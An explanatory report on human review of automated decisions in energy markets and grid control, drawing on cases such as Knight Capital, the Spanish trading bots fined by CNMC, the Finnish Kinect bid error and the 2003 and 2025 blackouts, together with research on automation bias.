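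The 2026 revision is more flexible about software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if it meets the other conditions and only one option is clinically appropriate. A single recommendation is easier to approve without thinking, but adding unsuitable alternatives would not improve the clinician's review.

A similar test for a control room would be whether the operator could see the measurements, forecast and contingency analysis behind a proposed switching action and had time to examine them. It would distinguish an advisory tool that showed this information from one that showed only a breaker number and a confirm button. The test would still be weaker than a requirement for evidence from outside the tool.

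## What goes wrong when software acts without review?

Software that acts without review can repeat a mistake faster than people can stop it, pursue the wrong goal, or act on a wrong input or setting. Operators and companies that use such software can also disrupt each other. The real cases below involved conventional software, while the evidence about operators using AI comes from simulations. Human approval of each action would have been too slow in most of these cases, but an earlier check could have prevented some of them.

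### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Like an energy trader's execution algorithm, it split large orders into smaller ones.

According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, the fault went back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg sent small orders to the market, and a counter stopped it once they had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

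In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed the code over several days, but a technician missed one of its eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. In all, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 per order.

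Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where this one came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

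The technology team then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working, so the flag started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Although nobody could have approved millions of orders one by one, a person could have checked the installation. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event.

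A pre-set limit could also have contained the loss. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a limit that blocked new orders would have stopped the trading almost at once.

Knight had rolled out the code gradually, but the earlier days of installation gave no warning because Power Peg stayed idle until orders with the flag arrived. A useful trial would have sent one small order through each server and checked that trading stopped. This trial would also have needed an enforced limit, because a single order could make Power Peg trade without end.

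Knight had a similar but smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but didn't examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 event, its first under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

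### Bots that filled a queue in Spain

In 2024, the Spanish energy regulator CNMC fined three companies whose trading bots had flooded the intraday market with orders. CNMC treated this as deliberate manipulation. In its account, the bots worked as the companies intended, getting their offers to the front of a queue.

A place in the queue was valuable because of how OMIE, the Spanish exchange, ran the market in 2022. Trading in power for the next day opened at 15:10. OMIE checked offers in the order they arrived, using a single queue for all products. In the evening, it suspended the offers during an auction and then reactivated them in the same order. New capacity for exports to France often became available around 22:00, and buyers across the border were paying much more than buyers in Spain. If the border had room for 10 more megawatt-hours and two companies had each offered 10 at the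 same price, only the company whose offer had arrived first that afternoon would sell at the high price.

CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024) describes how Axpo's bot allegedly sent large numbers of offers that the company knew OMIE would reject. While OMIE's computer processed these, rivals' offers had to wait, which gave Axpo a better chance of getting a valid offer in first. On 7 December 2022, Axpo submitted 281 identical offers for one delivery hour within 46 seconds. OMIE accepted one and rejected the rest.

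Over three months, Axpo submitted 20,480 offers to sell power for the next day. OMIE rejected 89% of them, and Axpo cancelled more than half of the rest. CNMC concluded that the company had intended to trade on fewer than 5% of all the offers. CNMC describes Axpo's bot as a high-frequency algorithm, but it may not have used AI, since conventional software can easily send the same offer repeatedly.

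ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024) lists fines of €6 million for Gesternova and €1.5 million for Axpo. A third company, Neuro Energía, was fined €1,081,502. CNMC (2024) found that the company had coordinated the digital certificates of 34 market participants over 125 trading sessions.

Axpo contested the accusations, arguing that the rules rewarded speed, that other companies had created the queue, and that rivals couldn't have been misled by offers they couldn't see. It admitted to ignoring the minimum time between messages on only two days. CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Gesternova S.A* (2024) records similar arguments from Gesternova, which also said it had wanted to sell the power it offered. CNMC replied to Axpo that fake offers give a false signal about supply, and that this counts as manipulation even if the price doesn't change. In its report for the first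 quarter of 2026, ACER still described the decisions against all three companies as subject to appeal.

A review step inside the company would have helped only if the reviewer had objected to the strategy. A trader who wants to be first in the queue has no reason to stop a bot that gets them there. An independent compliance officer might have stopped it, but would have needed to ask how it affected other companies as well as whether it made money. A slower rollout wouldn't have solved the problem, because a successful trial would have encouraged the company to continue.

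From October 2022, OMIE set a minimum time between a participant's messages and rejected any that came too soon. CNMC gives this minimum as eight seconds, while Axpo refers to 80 milliseconds. But the rejected messages still took up time in the queue, so a bot could use them to delay other offers. In December, OMIE recorded more than 20,000 submissions in five minutes, of which only one was valid. The limit would have worked better if it had blocked the extra messages before they joined the queue.

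Gesternova also pointed out that the limit applied to each participant separately, so a company that controlled several could take turns sending messages from each. With 34 participants and a minimum of eight seconds between messages, a company could send about four messages a second without breaking the rule.

OMIE disabled Gesternova's bot on 16 December and Axpo's on 20 December. Gesternova says it had a new one approved by 5 January. The more lasting change came on 4 March 2023, when new market rules began ranking offers by price instead of arrival time, so a company could no longer get ahead of a cheaper offer just by being faster.

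### Wrong settings on the grid

Automatic grid protection can disconnect healthy equipment if someone sets it incorrectly. NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018) describes a case that began with maintenance on a 500-kilovolt line. Field staff put part of a relay in the wrong position, which switched on protection meant for the short piece of conductor that remains connected when a line is isolated. When more power began to flow, the protection responded as if the line had a fault, and part of the grid then collapsed.

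A wrong input can affect many power plants at once. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a grid company's quarterly update of its network model. A data conversion error caused the company's automatic generation control to send invalid instructions to its power plants. The company discovered the problem when the difference between its planned and actual power exchange moved outside the normal range.

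Protection systems should disconnect wind farms when a disturbance could damage the equipment, but keep them running through brief dips in voltage. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists an event in which the grid lost 540 megawatts of wind generation. It names incorrect protection settings and poorly maintained backup power supplies as causes of such losses.

In September 2016, tornadoes damaged several power lines in South Australia and caused a series of voltage dips. Automatic protection at nine wind farms cut their output by 456 megawatts in under seven seconds, according to ESIG's *Large Disturbance Events Involving Unexpected Behavior from IBRs*. More power then flowed in from neighbouring Victoria, until the connection between the two states overloaded and disconnected automatically. South Australia didn't have enough generation of its own, and the state lost power.

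The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has counted ten disturbances since 2016 in which wind farms, solar plants and similar equipment unexpectedly reduced their output, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. Poor computer models of the equipment contributed to these events because planners couldn't predict how it would respond.

Most of these conventional systems act too quickly for a person to approve each action, so it is better to require review before someone changes a setting or loads a new model. A second person could have checked the relay's position before the maintenance crew put it back into use.

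An additional pre-set limit helps in some of these cases. A fixed check of each plant's instructions against its physical limits, similar to the one PJM uses, would catch an instruction to produce 900 megawatts at a plant that can produce only 500, but not an instruction to produce 300 instead of 400. A faulty relay's setting is itself a pre-set limit, so a second limit helps only if it doesn't depend on the same wrong information.

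The grid company with the faulty model could also have introduced it more slowly, by first running it in shadow mode, where a tool receives live data but its output affects nothing, and comparing its instructions with the old model's. A similar precaution for new protection settings is to try them at one wind farm before using them at nine. But a trial would reveal little if the weather stayed calm, so planners would still need to simulate a storm.

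People can also cause a blackout by preventing an automatic scheme from acting. WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026) describes such a case from 2025. The grid company PacifiCorp had an automatic scheme in an area with many wind farms to disconnect some of them if a 500-kilovolt line went out. Before a planned outage of that line, operators raised the threshold at which the scheme would act, so that it wouldn't disconnect wind farms by accident.

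PacifiCorp's contingency analysis showed no problems, but it contained wrong settings, and some of its alarms were off. When the line went out of service, its power moved to a second large line. The voltage there collapsed, and relays disconnected that line within 0.4 seconds. The failure spread across the region in seconds, too quickly for operators to intervene. It disconnected more than 4,800 megawatts of generation and affected about 250,000 customers. The automatic scheme disconnected nothing because of its new threshold.

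It's uncertain how much of the blackout the scheme would have prevented. But an operator who disables automatic protection has to replace it with something that doesn't depend on a quick reaction. In Wyoming, this could have meant reducing the wind farms' output before taking the line out of service.

### When many grid operators use AI

Companies can also disrupt each other unintentionally, as two selling algorithms can when they repeatedly undercut each other's price. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar problem on a simulated grid as more of its operators gained AI. They describe the work in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper for the research organisation RAND.

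The operators in this simulation are companies that either run power plants or buy power for groups of customers. The plant companies try to keep their costs low, while the buyers gain from consumption. All of them lose points if supply and demand don't match. In each round, the program selects one company at random. That company can change how much it produces or consumes while the others keep their previous choices.

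The companies usually choose good options but sometimes choose bad ones. The probability of choosing a particular action *a* is:

exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of exp(*T* × *u*) for all available actions

Here, *u* is the payoff from an action, and *T* determines how strongly the company prefers high payoffs. If *T* is 1 and a company has two options, with payoffs of 3 and 0, it will choose the worse one about 5% of the time.

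The simulation doesn't contain an actual AI model. In the main experiment, "having AI" means that a company can choose from all possible actions, while a company without AI can choose only actions close to its current one. For example, the owner of a plant producing 50 megawatts might be able to choose any output from 0 to 100 with AI, but only from 45 to 55 without it. A company with AI can therefore make much larger mistakes.

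Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each setting, with between one and twelve AI users of each type. With few AI users, the grid's total score rose towards its maximum and mostly stayed there. With more AI users, the score rose faster, but more simulations then fell into a much worse state. The average final score was around −15,000 with few AI users and about −4.5 million in the bad state.

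A single large mistake could trigger this fall. The next company might be unable to change its output enough to compensate, or might make another mistake. Companies without AI helped keep the grid stable because their mistakes were small enough for others to correct.

The researchers also tested one pre-set limit. When they allowed companies with AI to choose only actions close to their current one, the simulations settled at a score of about −970,000, much better than the bad state but much worse than the best results. A looser limit might have performed better. Other advantages of AI, such as faster decisions and more reliable communications, didn't cause the same fall in performance.

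This is weak evidence about what would happen on a real grid. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they had adapted, and some simulations fell into the bad state even before they added the differences between companies with and without AI. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the most stable mix had three or six AI users of each type. Most importantly, the simulated grid has no system operator that can instruct several power plants at once. Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that such an operator might be able to repair the damage.

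In the simulation, companies without AI have too few options to correct a large mistake. People with the same freedom as the AI to make large changes, and the same chance of choosing badly, would cause the same problem. RAND writes in an article about this research that operators without AI "struggled to make sense of" the moves made by those with it, but the simulated companies don't try to interpret each other's moves.

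Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight but didn't simulate a review step. An operator who checked only one company's actions might miss the problem, since it depends on what the other companies can do. A slower rollout could be misleading, because if the grid works well while only a few companies use AI, each of their trials will look like a success. Someone would have to monitor the whole grid and be able to stop more companies from adopting the tool. RAND's article suggests that regulators require companies to report their use of AI, which would at least show how many are using it.

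### What about AI agents?

None of these cases involved an AI agent built on a language model. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (2026) notes that few research results on such agents contain enough detail to judge whether the agents are ready for operational use. Its researchers planned 480 runs to test one agent, using language models from two suppliers, six prompts and four grid sizes, with ten attempts at each combination. The tasks were studies for new grid connections, not control of a live grid.

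The risk is greater when an agent can also send commands. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews research on agents for power grids and warns of systemic failures when their reasoning and software tools are connected to critical functions. Suppose a plant is producing 400 megawatts and an operator asks an agent to reduce output by 20, but the agent misunderstands and tries to reduce it to 20. If the plant can safely run at 20 megawatts, a check against its physical limits won't catch the mistake, but a rule that no single command may change output by more than 50 megawatts would.

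## How do errors get past a human reviewer?

A reviewer may approve a wrong figure because it came from software that is usually right. This probably contributed to a Finnish trading error that cost one company tens of millions of euros. A reviewer can also miss a problem because an alarm has failed, or notice it too late to act. These failures contributed to large blackouts in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025.

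### A wind forecast multiplied by a thousand

On Thursday 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a Nordic subsidiary of the US company World Kinect, was preparing its Finnish bids for the next day. It meant to buy power, but a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by a thousand, so the company seemed to have an enormous surplus to sell. A stand-in trader who didn't know about the error submitted the final offer to Nord Pool. This is Kinect's account to the Finnish energy regulator, Energiavirasto, as reported in Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?* The regulator removed many details before releasing the account, including exactly how the error arose.

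Kinect offered an average of 5,787 megawatts for every hour of Friday. Finland was consuming about 11,000 megawatts at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023), so the company had offered to supply about half the country's demand.

The price on the offer made the mistake much worse. Kinect offered the power at −€500 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the auction allowed, according to the Finnish government's account in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). A seller who bids this low agrees to deliver at whatever price the auction sets, which can make sense for a wind farm that expects a far higher price. The auction accepts the cheapest offers first, so Kinect's non-existent power displaced real power plants. The Finnish price was −€500 from 2 p.m. to midnight and averaged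 −€203 over the whole day, compared with about €35 for the Nordic region.

When the price is negative, the seller pays the buyer. Kinect had sold 5,787 megawatts for 24 hours, or 138,888 megawatt-hours. Argus Media's *Finland probes investigation into bidding error* (2023) gives the exact average price as −€203.40 per megawatt-hour, so Kinect owed about €28 million for power it didn't have. It then had to buy that power on the intraday market, where offers were roughly €70–80 per megawatt-hour, according to the Finnish government. The table assumes that Kinect sold the same volume every hour and bought all of it back at those prices.

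| Transaction | Volume | Price per MWh | Cost to Kinect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling in the ten hours at the minimum price | 57,870 MWh | −€500 | €28.9 million |
| Selling in the other 14 hours | 81,018 MWh | About €8 on average | €0.7 million of income |
| Buying the power back | 138,888 MWh | €70–80 | €9.7–11.1 million |
| Total | | | About €38–39 million |

Suomenmaa reports a loss of about €50 million, but the loss appears slightly smaller in the parent company's accounts. In World Kinect's *Form 8-K* (2024), gross profit for the quarter was $232.4 million, or $280.4 million without the bid error. The difference of $48 million was worth about €44 million at the time. The gap between the two loss figures could come from purchases at higher prices, imbalance charges, or the power Kinect had originally meant to buy.

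The loss could have been far larger. Other companies knew that Kinect had to buy, and the intraday market allowed prices up to €10,000 per megawatt-hour. At that price, buying everything back would have cost almost €1.4 billion, while the parent company's equity was about $1.9 billion. The Finnish government noted that generators did not take advantage of the situation.

The false price also created a risk for the grid, because it gave plant owners a reason to shut down and customers a reason to use more power. At 20:04 that evening, Fingrid, the Finnish system operator, published *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices and no price steer* (2023). Fingrid asked companies to bring their withdrawn plants back through the intraday market and hoped that consumers would use no more than on a normal Friday. Consumption nevertheless rose to the highest level of the year. Finland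 had enough power plants, so the main danger was that their owners would leave them off because of the low price. The owners kept them ready, however, and Kinect bought nearly all the power it owed.

### The mistake was easy to check

Kinect's offer was close to the peak output of all Finland's wind turbines that winter, which Pekka Salomaa, a director at the trade association Finnish Energy, put at just under 6,000 megawatts. Salomaa wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts. That would explain the thousandfold error, since a forecast of 6,000 kilowatts is only 6 megawatts.

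Comparing the forecast with the wind farm's capacity would have exposed the error. If the farm could produce at most 30 megawatts, a forecast of about 5,800 would be more than 190 times its capacity, and even a limit set ten times too high would have blocked it. Such an error is much easier to catch than the one in Nord Pool's example, where a trader enters 300 megawatts instead of 200.

The trader could also have caught the error without knowing the capacity, by comparing the bid with the previous day's. Kinect had meant to buy but was now selling, and the Finnish government estimated that the offer was about 100 times larger than normal.

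Kinect also had time to make these checks before bidding closed at noon, so its mistake got through under conditions unusually well suited to human review. A second reviewer would have helped only if they used different evidence, because checking the offer against the forecast would have shown that the two matched.

The power exchanges were another possible safeguard. According to the Finnish government, they did not react while bidding was open or after the results came out, and then refused to correct the obvious mistake. Finland asked the European Commission to change the market rules to allow and require exchanges to correct such errors.

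### What happened to Kinect and Nord Pool

The Nordic regulators investigated whether Nord Pool had broken its obligations as an exchange. The Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority closed the inquiry on 8 October 2024 without finding a breach, but asked Nord Pool to keep strengthening its safeguards (*Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland*, 2024). An exchange can therefore follow all the rules and still accept an erroneous offer like this one, which supports Finland's argument that the rules were the problem.

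Energiavirasto took longer to decide Kinect's case. On 11 December 2025, it decided that the company had broken the EU's ban on market manipulation, which covers misleading orders even if they are accidental. It cannot impose a fine itself, so it asked Finland's Market Court to do so. According to ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi*, the proposed fine is €9.25 million, or 5.5% of the subsidiary's 2023 turnover. The law allows up to 10%. It was the first fine Energiavirasto had proposed under REMIT.

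World Kinect said in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, that it would "vigorously defend" itself in court. The proposed fine is 430 times the one Lithuania gave its system operator, Litgrid, for an erroneous order. Kinect's error affected a whole day instead of one hour, and Finland's energy regulator, Energiavirasto, found that it moved prices beyond Finland, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomen sähkömarkkinat sotkeneelle firmalle vaaditaan 9 miljoonan sakkoa*.

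### Was it automation bias?

Automation bias can make people follow a machine's output without checking other evidence, as when a trader submits an impossible bid because the software calculated it. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The bias can also cause errors of omission, in which people miss something the machine fails to report, as when an operator overlooks a failed line because no alarm sounded.

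Kinect's case looks like an error of commission, but the published facts aren't enough to confirm it. The stand-in may have seen the total and trusted it, or may never have looked at it. The usual trader may have known that the forecast arrived in the wrong unit and corrected it by hand every morning. In that case, the main failure was that nobody told the stand-in. Kinect blamed a combination of unfortunate and exceptional circumstances.

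The explanation matters for choosing a remedy. Training people to distrust the software might help with the first problem, and written handover notes would help with the last. A preset limit on bid size would have worked in every case, because it doesn't depend on what the trader knew or noticed. The kind of software Kinect used is also unclear. A spreadsheet could have produced the same bid as an advanced AI model, and a trader could have trusted either.

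Trusting software is often reasonable, and checking a forecast can seem like a waste of time after it has been sensible on 300 mornings in a row. A quick check is still worthwhile because the possible loss can be so large. Comparing a bid with the wind farm's capacity might take a minute, or about six hours a year for daily auctions. Even if an error like Kinect's happened only once in a thousand years, a loss of €44 million would average €44,000 a year, far more than six hours of a trader's time costs.

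This calculation works because the check is quick and reliably catches the error. It would not justify asking traders to recalculate every forecast. It also assumes that the trader still makes the comparison on the thousandth morning, having never found an error. Software is better at this check because it makes the comparison every time. The trader's time is better spent on checks that the software can't do, such as finding out whether a turbine is out of service.

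### When no alarm sounds

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power. The US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in its 2004 final report that operators in Ohio had not understood how weak their grid had become, partly because two important pieces of software had stopped working.

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed at 14:14. Operators relied on it to alert them when a line disconnected. They received no new alarms and no warning that the software had failed, so the grid seemed normal to them as it got worse.

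Between 15:05 and 15:42, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and disconnected. The first was carrying only 44% of its limit, so even an operator watching for overloads would have had little reason to worry about it. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

FirstEnergy's computer staff knew about part of the problem because they had received an automatic message that a server had failed. They restarted the servers but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The operators did not recognise the alarm failure until about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after it began.

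The regional reliability coordinator, MISO, might have noticed the danger instead. It used a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from incomplete and sometimes inconsistent measurements. Contingency analysis starts from this result. Shortly after noon, the estimator stopped producing usable results because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst turned off its automatic runs, corrected the data, and forgot to turn the runs back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because another disconnected line was missing from its data. It started working properly at 16:04, about two minutes before the loss of a further line caused the blackout to spread uncontrollably.

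The operators did have other evidence. At 14:32, a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, for which FirstEnergy had no alarm. Other control rooms and power plants called later. A reviewer needs this kind of independent evidence, but the operators didn't put it together in time. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last critical line failed might have prevented the wider blackout. By the time the operators realised that their alarms weren't working, they had less than 25 minutes to find this remedy and carry it out.

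The software failures were only one cause of the blackout. The Task Force also criticised FirstEnergy's inadequate tree-trimming and its poor understanding of its own grid. With working alarms, the operators would have had a better chance to respond, but they might still have chosen the wrong remedy or hesitated to cut off customers.

Human review doesn't protect against an AI tool's omissions, because a reviewer can stop only actions that someone has proposed. If the tool fails to predict an overload, the operator gets no recommendation to approve or reject. Every decision in the operator's log could be correct even while the grid was heading for a blackout.

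Operators therefore need to tell "no problem found" from "no calculation made". A NERC standard, TOP-010, now requires a separate monitor that notifies operators if the alarm software fails. An AI tool could similarly show when it last received data and when it last completed a calculation. Such a display would have revealed both failures in 2003. It would not reveal that a tool running on time has learned to overlook a rare kind of fault, so operators also need a way to look for problems without relying on the tool's alerts.

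### When people act too late

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was partly a problem of speed. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and automatic protection began disconnecting power plants. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so their loss pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect.

Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain, control room staff switched these reactors by hand and could also ask conventional power plants to absorb more reactive power. Most wind and solar plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, so they didn't respond automatically when the voltage changed.

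In the half-hour before the blackout, operators were dealing with a different problem, two oscillations in which the grid's power and voltage swung back and forth. They reduced exports to France and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. According to the Spanish government's 2025 investigation, the system operator Red Eléctrica began arranging at 12:26 to start another gas plant in the south. The plant could not have been ready until about 14:00.

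The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the grid had collapsed by 12:33:24. A person can't work out what is happening, choose a reactor and connect it in those 27 seconds, let alone repeat this at several substations. In its 2026 final report, the expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European system operators, attributed the blackout to a combination of causes, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and the rapid disconnection of power plants.

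Manual control had worked on many earlier days when the voltage changed slowly, which can make it hard to see that it depends on having enough time. Requiring a person to approve an AI tool's recommendations has the same weakness. A tool might have recommended the right reactor at 12:33, but if an operator had to approve the recommendation, the grid would probably have collapsed first.

People had only seconds to react to the voltage problem, but they had hours beforehand to review the plan for controlling it and reduce the risk. Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control the voltage that day. One became unavailable the evening before, and the operator did not replace it. Red Eléctrica and the power companies disagree about how much this mattered. The operator says that plants failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required, while the companies say that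 the operator scheduled too few plants.

More automation would not necessarily have prevented the blackout. Automatic voltage control could have responded in time, but the automatic disconnection of plants made the situation worse. Each plant disconnected to protect its own equipment, and nobody could intervene when the disconnections together endangered the whole grid.

### Losing the skill to review

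The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more gradual problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the jobs of watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs.

Taking over from a tool requires skills that fade without use. An operator who finds remedies for overloaded lines every day learns which substations matter and how the grid tends to respond. An operator who mostly approves a tool's remedies gets less of this practice. When the tool fails, the operator has to do the whole job by hand, probably in unusual conditions, after months of doing only the easiest part.

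Watching is also difficult because, according to research Bainbridge cited, people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Automatic alarms can help, but someone has to notice if the alarms fail, as they did in Ohio. If the computer makes better decisions than the operator by considering more information, the operator can't check a decision by repeating it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

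A more accurate tool can make reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose an operator reviews ten recommendations per shift and works 200 shifts a year. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, the operator sees about 20 wrong ones a year and stays in the habit of looking for them. If only 0.01% are wrong, the operator sees one about every five years. The more accurate tool causes far fewer errors in total, but the operator gets almost no practice at catching them.

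Bainbridge also noticed that new automation can look safer than it is, because its first supervisors learned the job by hand. Later supervisors may never have done it that way. An energy company could therefore run a successful trial with experienced traders and get worse results ten years later with the same software. Marot and colleagues raised a similar worry about grid operators who come to rely on persuasive recommendations.

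Some skills, however, are no longer needed once a machine has taken over. Nobody needs to practise disconnecting a short circuit by hand, because no person could do it in time. The loss of skill matters when a person is the backup, so a company could reduce the problem by providing a different backup, such as a simpler program or a safe state in which the equipment can wait.

Practice can preserve the skills that people need. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or using simulators where that would be too risky. Once a day, a system operator could ask staff to find their own remedy for an overload before they see the tool's recommendation. But Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can program a simulator with a fault they haven't thought of, so training should teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as responses to familiar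 faults.

Reviewers also don't need all the skills of the people they replaced. A trader who can't forecast wind can still recognise Kinect's mistake if they know that one wind farm can't produce half of Finland's electricity. But people usually develop this sense of scale by working with the numbers, and a trader who only sees a finished bid and a confirm button may not develop it.

### Who takes the blame?

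It is easy to blame a reviewer who approves an error. In *Moral Crumple Zones: Cautionary Tales in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the companies behind it, despite having had little control over what happened.

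One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators then made the accident worse by reducing the flow of emergency cooling water. Their decision was wrong, but the design of the control room had misled them about the state of the plant.

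An approval step can create the same situation in a trading company. If a trader has only ten seconds to approve an order that turns out to be wrong, the tool's supplier can point to its contract terms, and the company's managers can point to the trader's name in the log. This can happen without anyone intending it, as a result of ordinary contracts, logs and job descriptions that each seem reasonable.

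When the mistake became public, Kinect called it an "internal system error", according to Bloomberg. The company later described it to the regulator as a human error, and only then mentioned the stand-in trader. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a person could have caused the faulty forecast and a system without adequate limits could have let it through. But the second draws more attention to individuals.

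However, Energiavirasto proposed fining the company, not the stand-in, and the company bore the trading loss. The Task Force on the 2003 blackout likewise directed much of its criticism at FirstEnergy's and MISO's tools, training and procedures. Official investigators can therefore look beyond the last person involved, but an employer may still dismiss that person, or colleagues may blame them.

Excusing reviewers in every case would also be wrong. Removing responsibility from people who could have stopped an error gives them less reason to check, and a company could protect its managers by blaming the system as easily as by blaming the trader. A fair judgement depends on whether the reviewer had enough time, access to evidence that could reveal the error, and the authority to refuse. FirstEnergy's operators lacked working alarms but received warnings by phone. The Spanish operators had almost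 no time in the final seconds, though the people who planned the day had more.

At Kinect, the auction rules allowed enough time for a check, and a trader could normally decline to submit an impossible bid. The published account doesn't show whether the stand-in had the wind farm's capacity at hand, or how much training they had. The company had much longer to prevent the error, because it could have set a maximum bid on any day before 23 November. That limit would have applied whoever was trading.

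## Does human review improve decisions in experiments?

In experiments, people usually make better decisions with a machine's advice than without it. On average, though, they do worse with advice than either the person or the machine alone, whichever is better. Wrong advice can also lead to worse decisions than no advice. Few of the participants were grid operators or energy traders, so how well the results apply to them depends on how closely each task resembles their work.

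### Pilots who received wrong advice

The older evidence comes from human factors research on conventional automation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing the state of the icing, and nine had a command display showing how to respond to it.

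Both displays helped pilots when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information handled the ice worse than pilots with no aid. Their performance was especially poor with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a status display may be the safer choice for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The two displays correspond to a tool that shows an operator a coming overload and one that also names the breaker to open. The pilots were professionals, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. But a pilot in icing conditions has little time to look for other evidence, whereas a grid operator can often test a remedy in a simulator first, so the experiment applies better to an operator who has two minutes to act than to a planner working on tomorrow's grid. With only nine pilots in each group, it also can't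 show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### Do trained crews have the same problem?

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise its main result as a trade-off. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on than people with less automation. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

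They measured the relationship between automation and performance with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means performance tended to rise with the degree of automation. The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over by hand after a breakdown. The trade-off was steeper, at 0.68 and −0.90, in experiments that compared a tool that only analysed the situation with one that also helped choose an action. Going from the first tool to the second is the same step as going from a status display to a command display.

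The evidence for the −0.90 is limited, because only six of the experiments crossed that boundary and at least two of those didn't measure how people coped after a breakdown. A breakdown also differs from bad advice, because an operator knows that a tool that goes blank has stopped working but may not suspect that a plausible recommendation is wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff tasks outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in the experiment with pilots, worsened it in another, and made no clear difference in the other two. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people took over after a failure, and it found no effect of the degree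 of automation.

The same two researchers then looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full-scale simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that crews with more automation were no worse at handling failures and were more aware of the situation.

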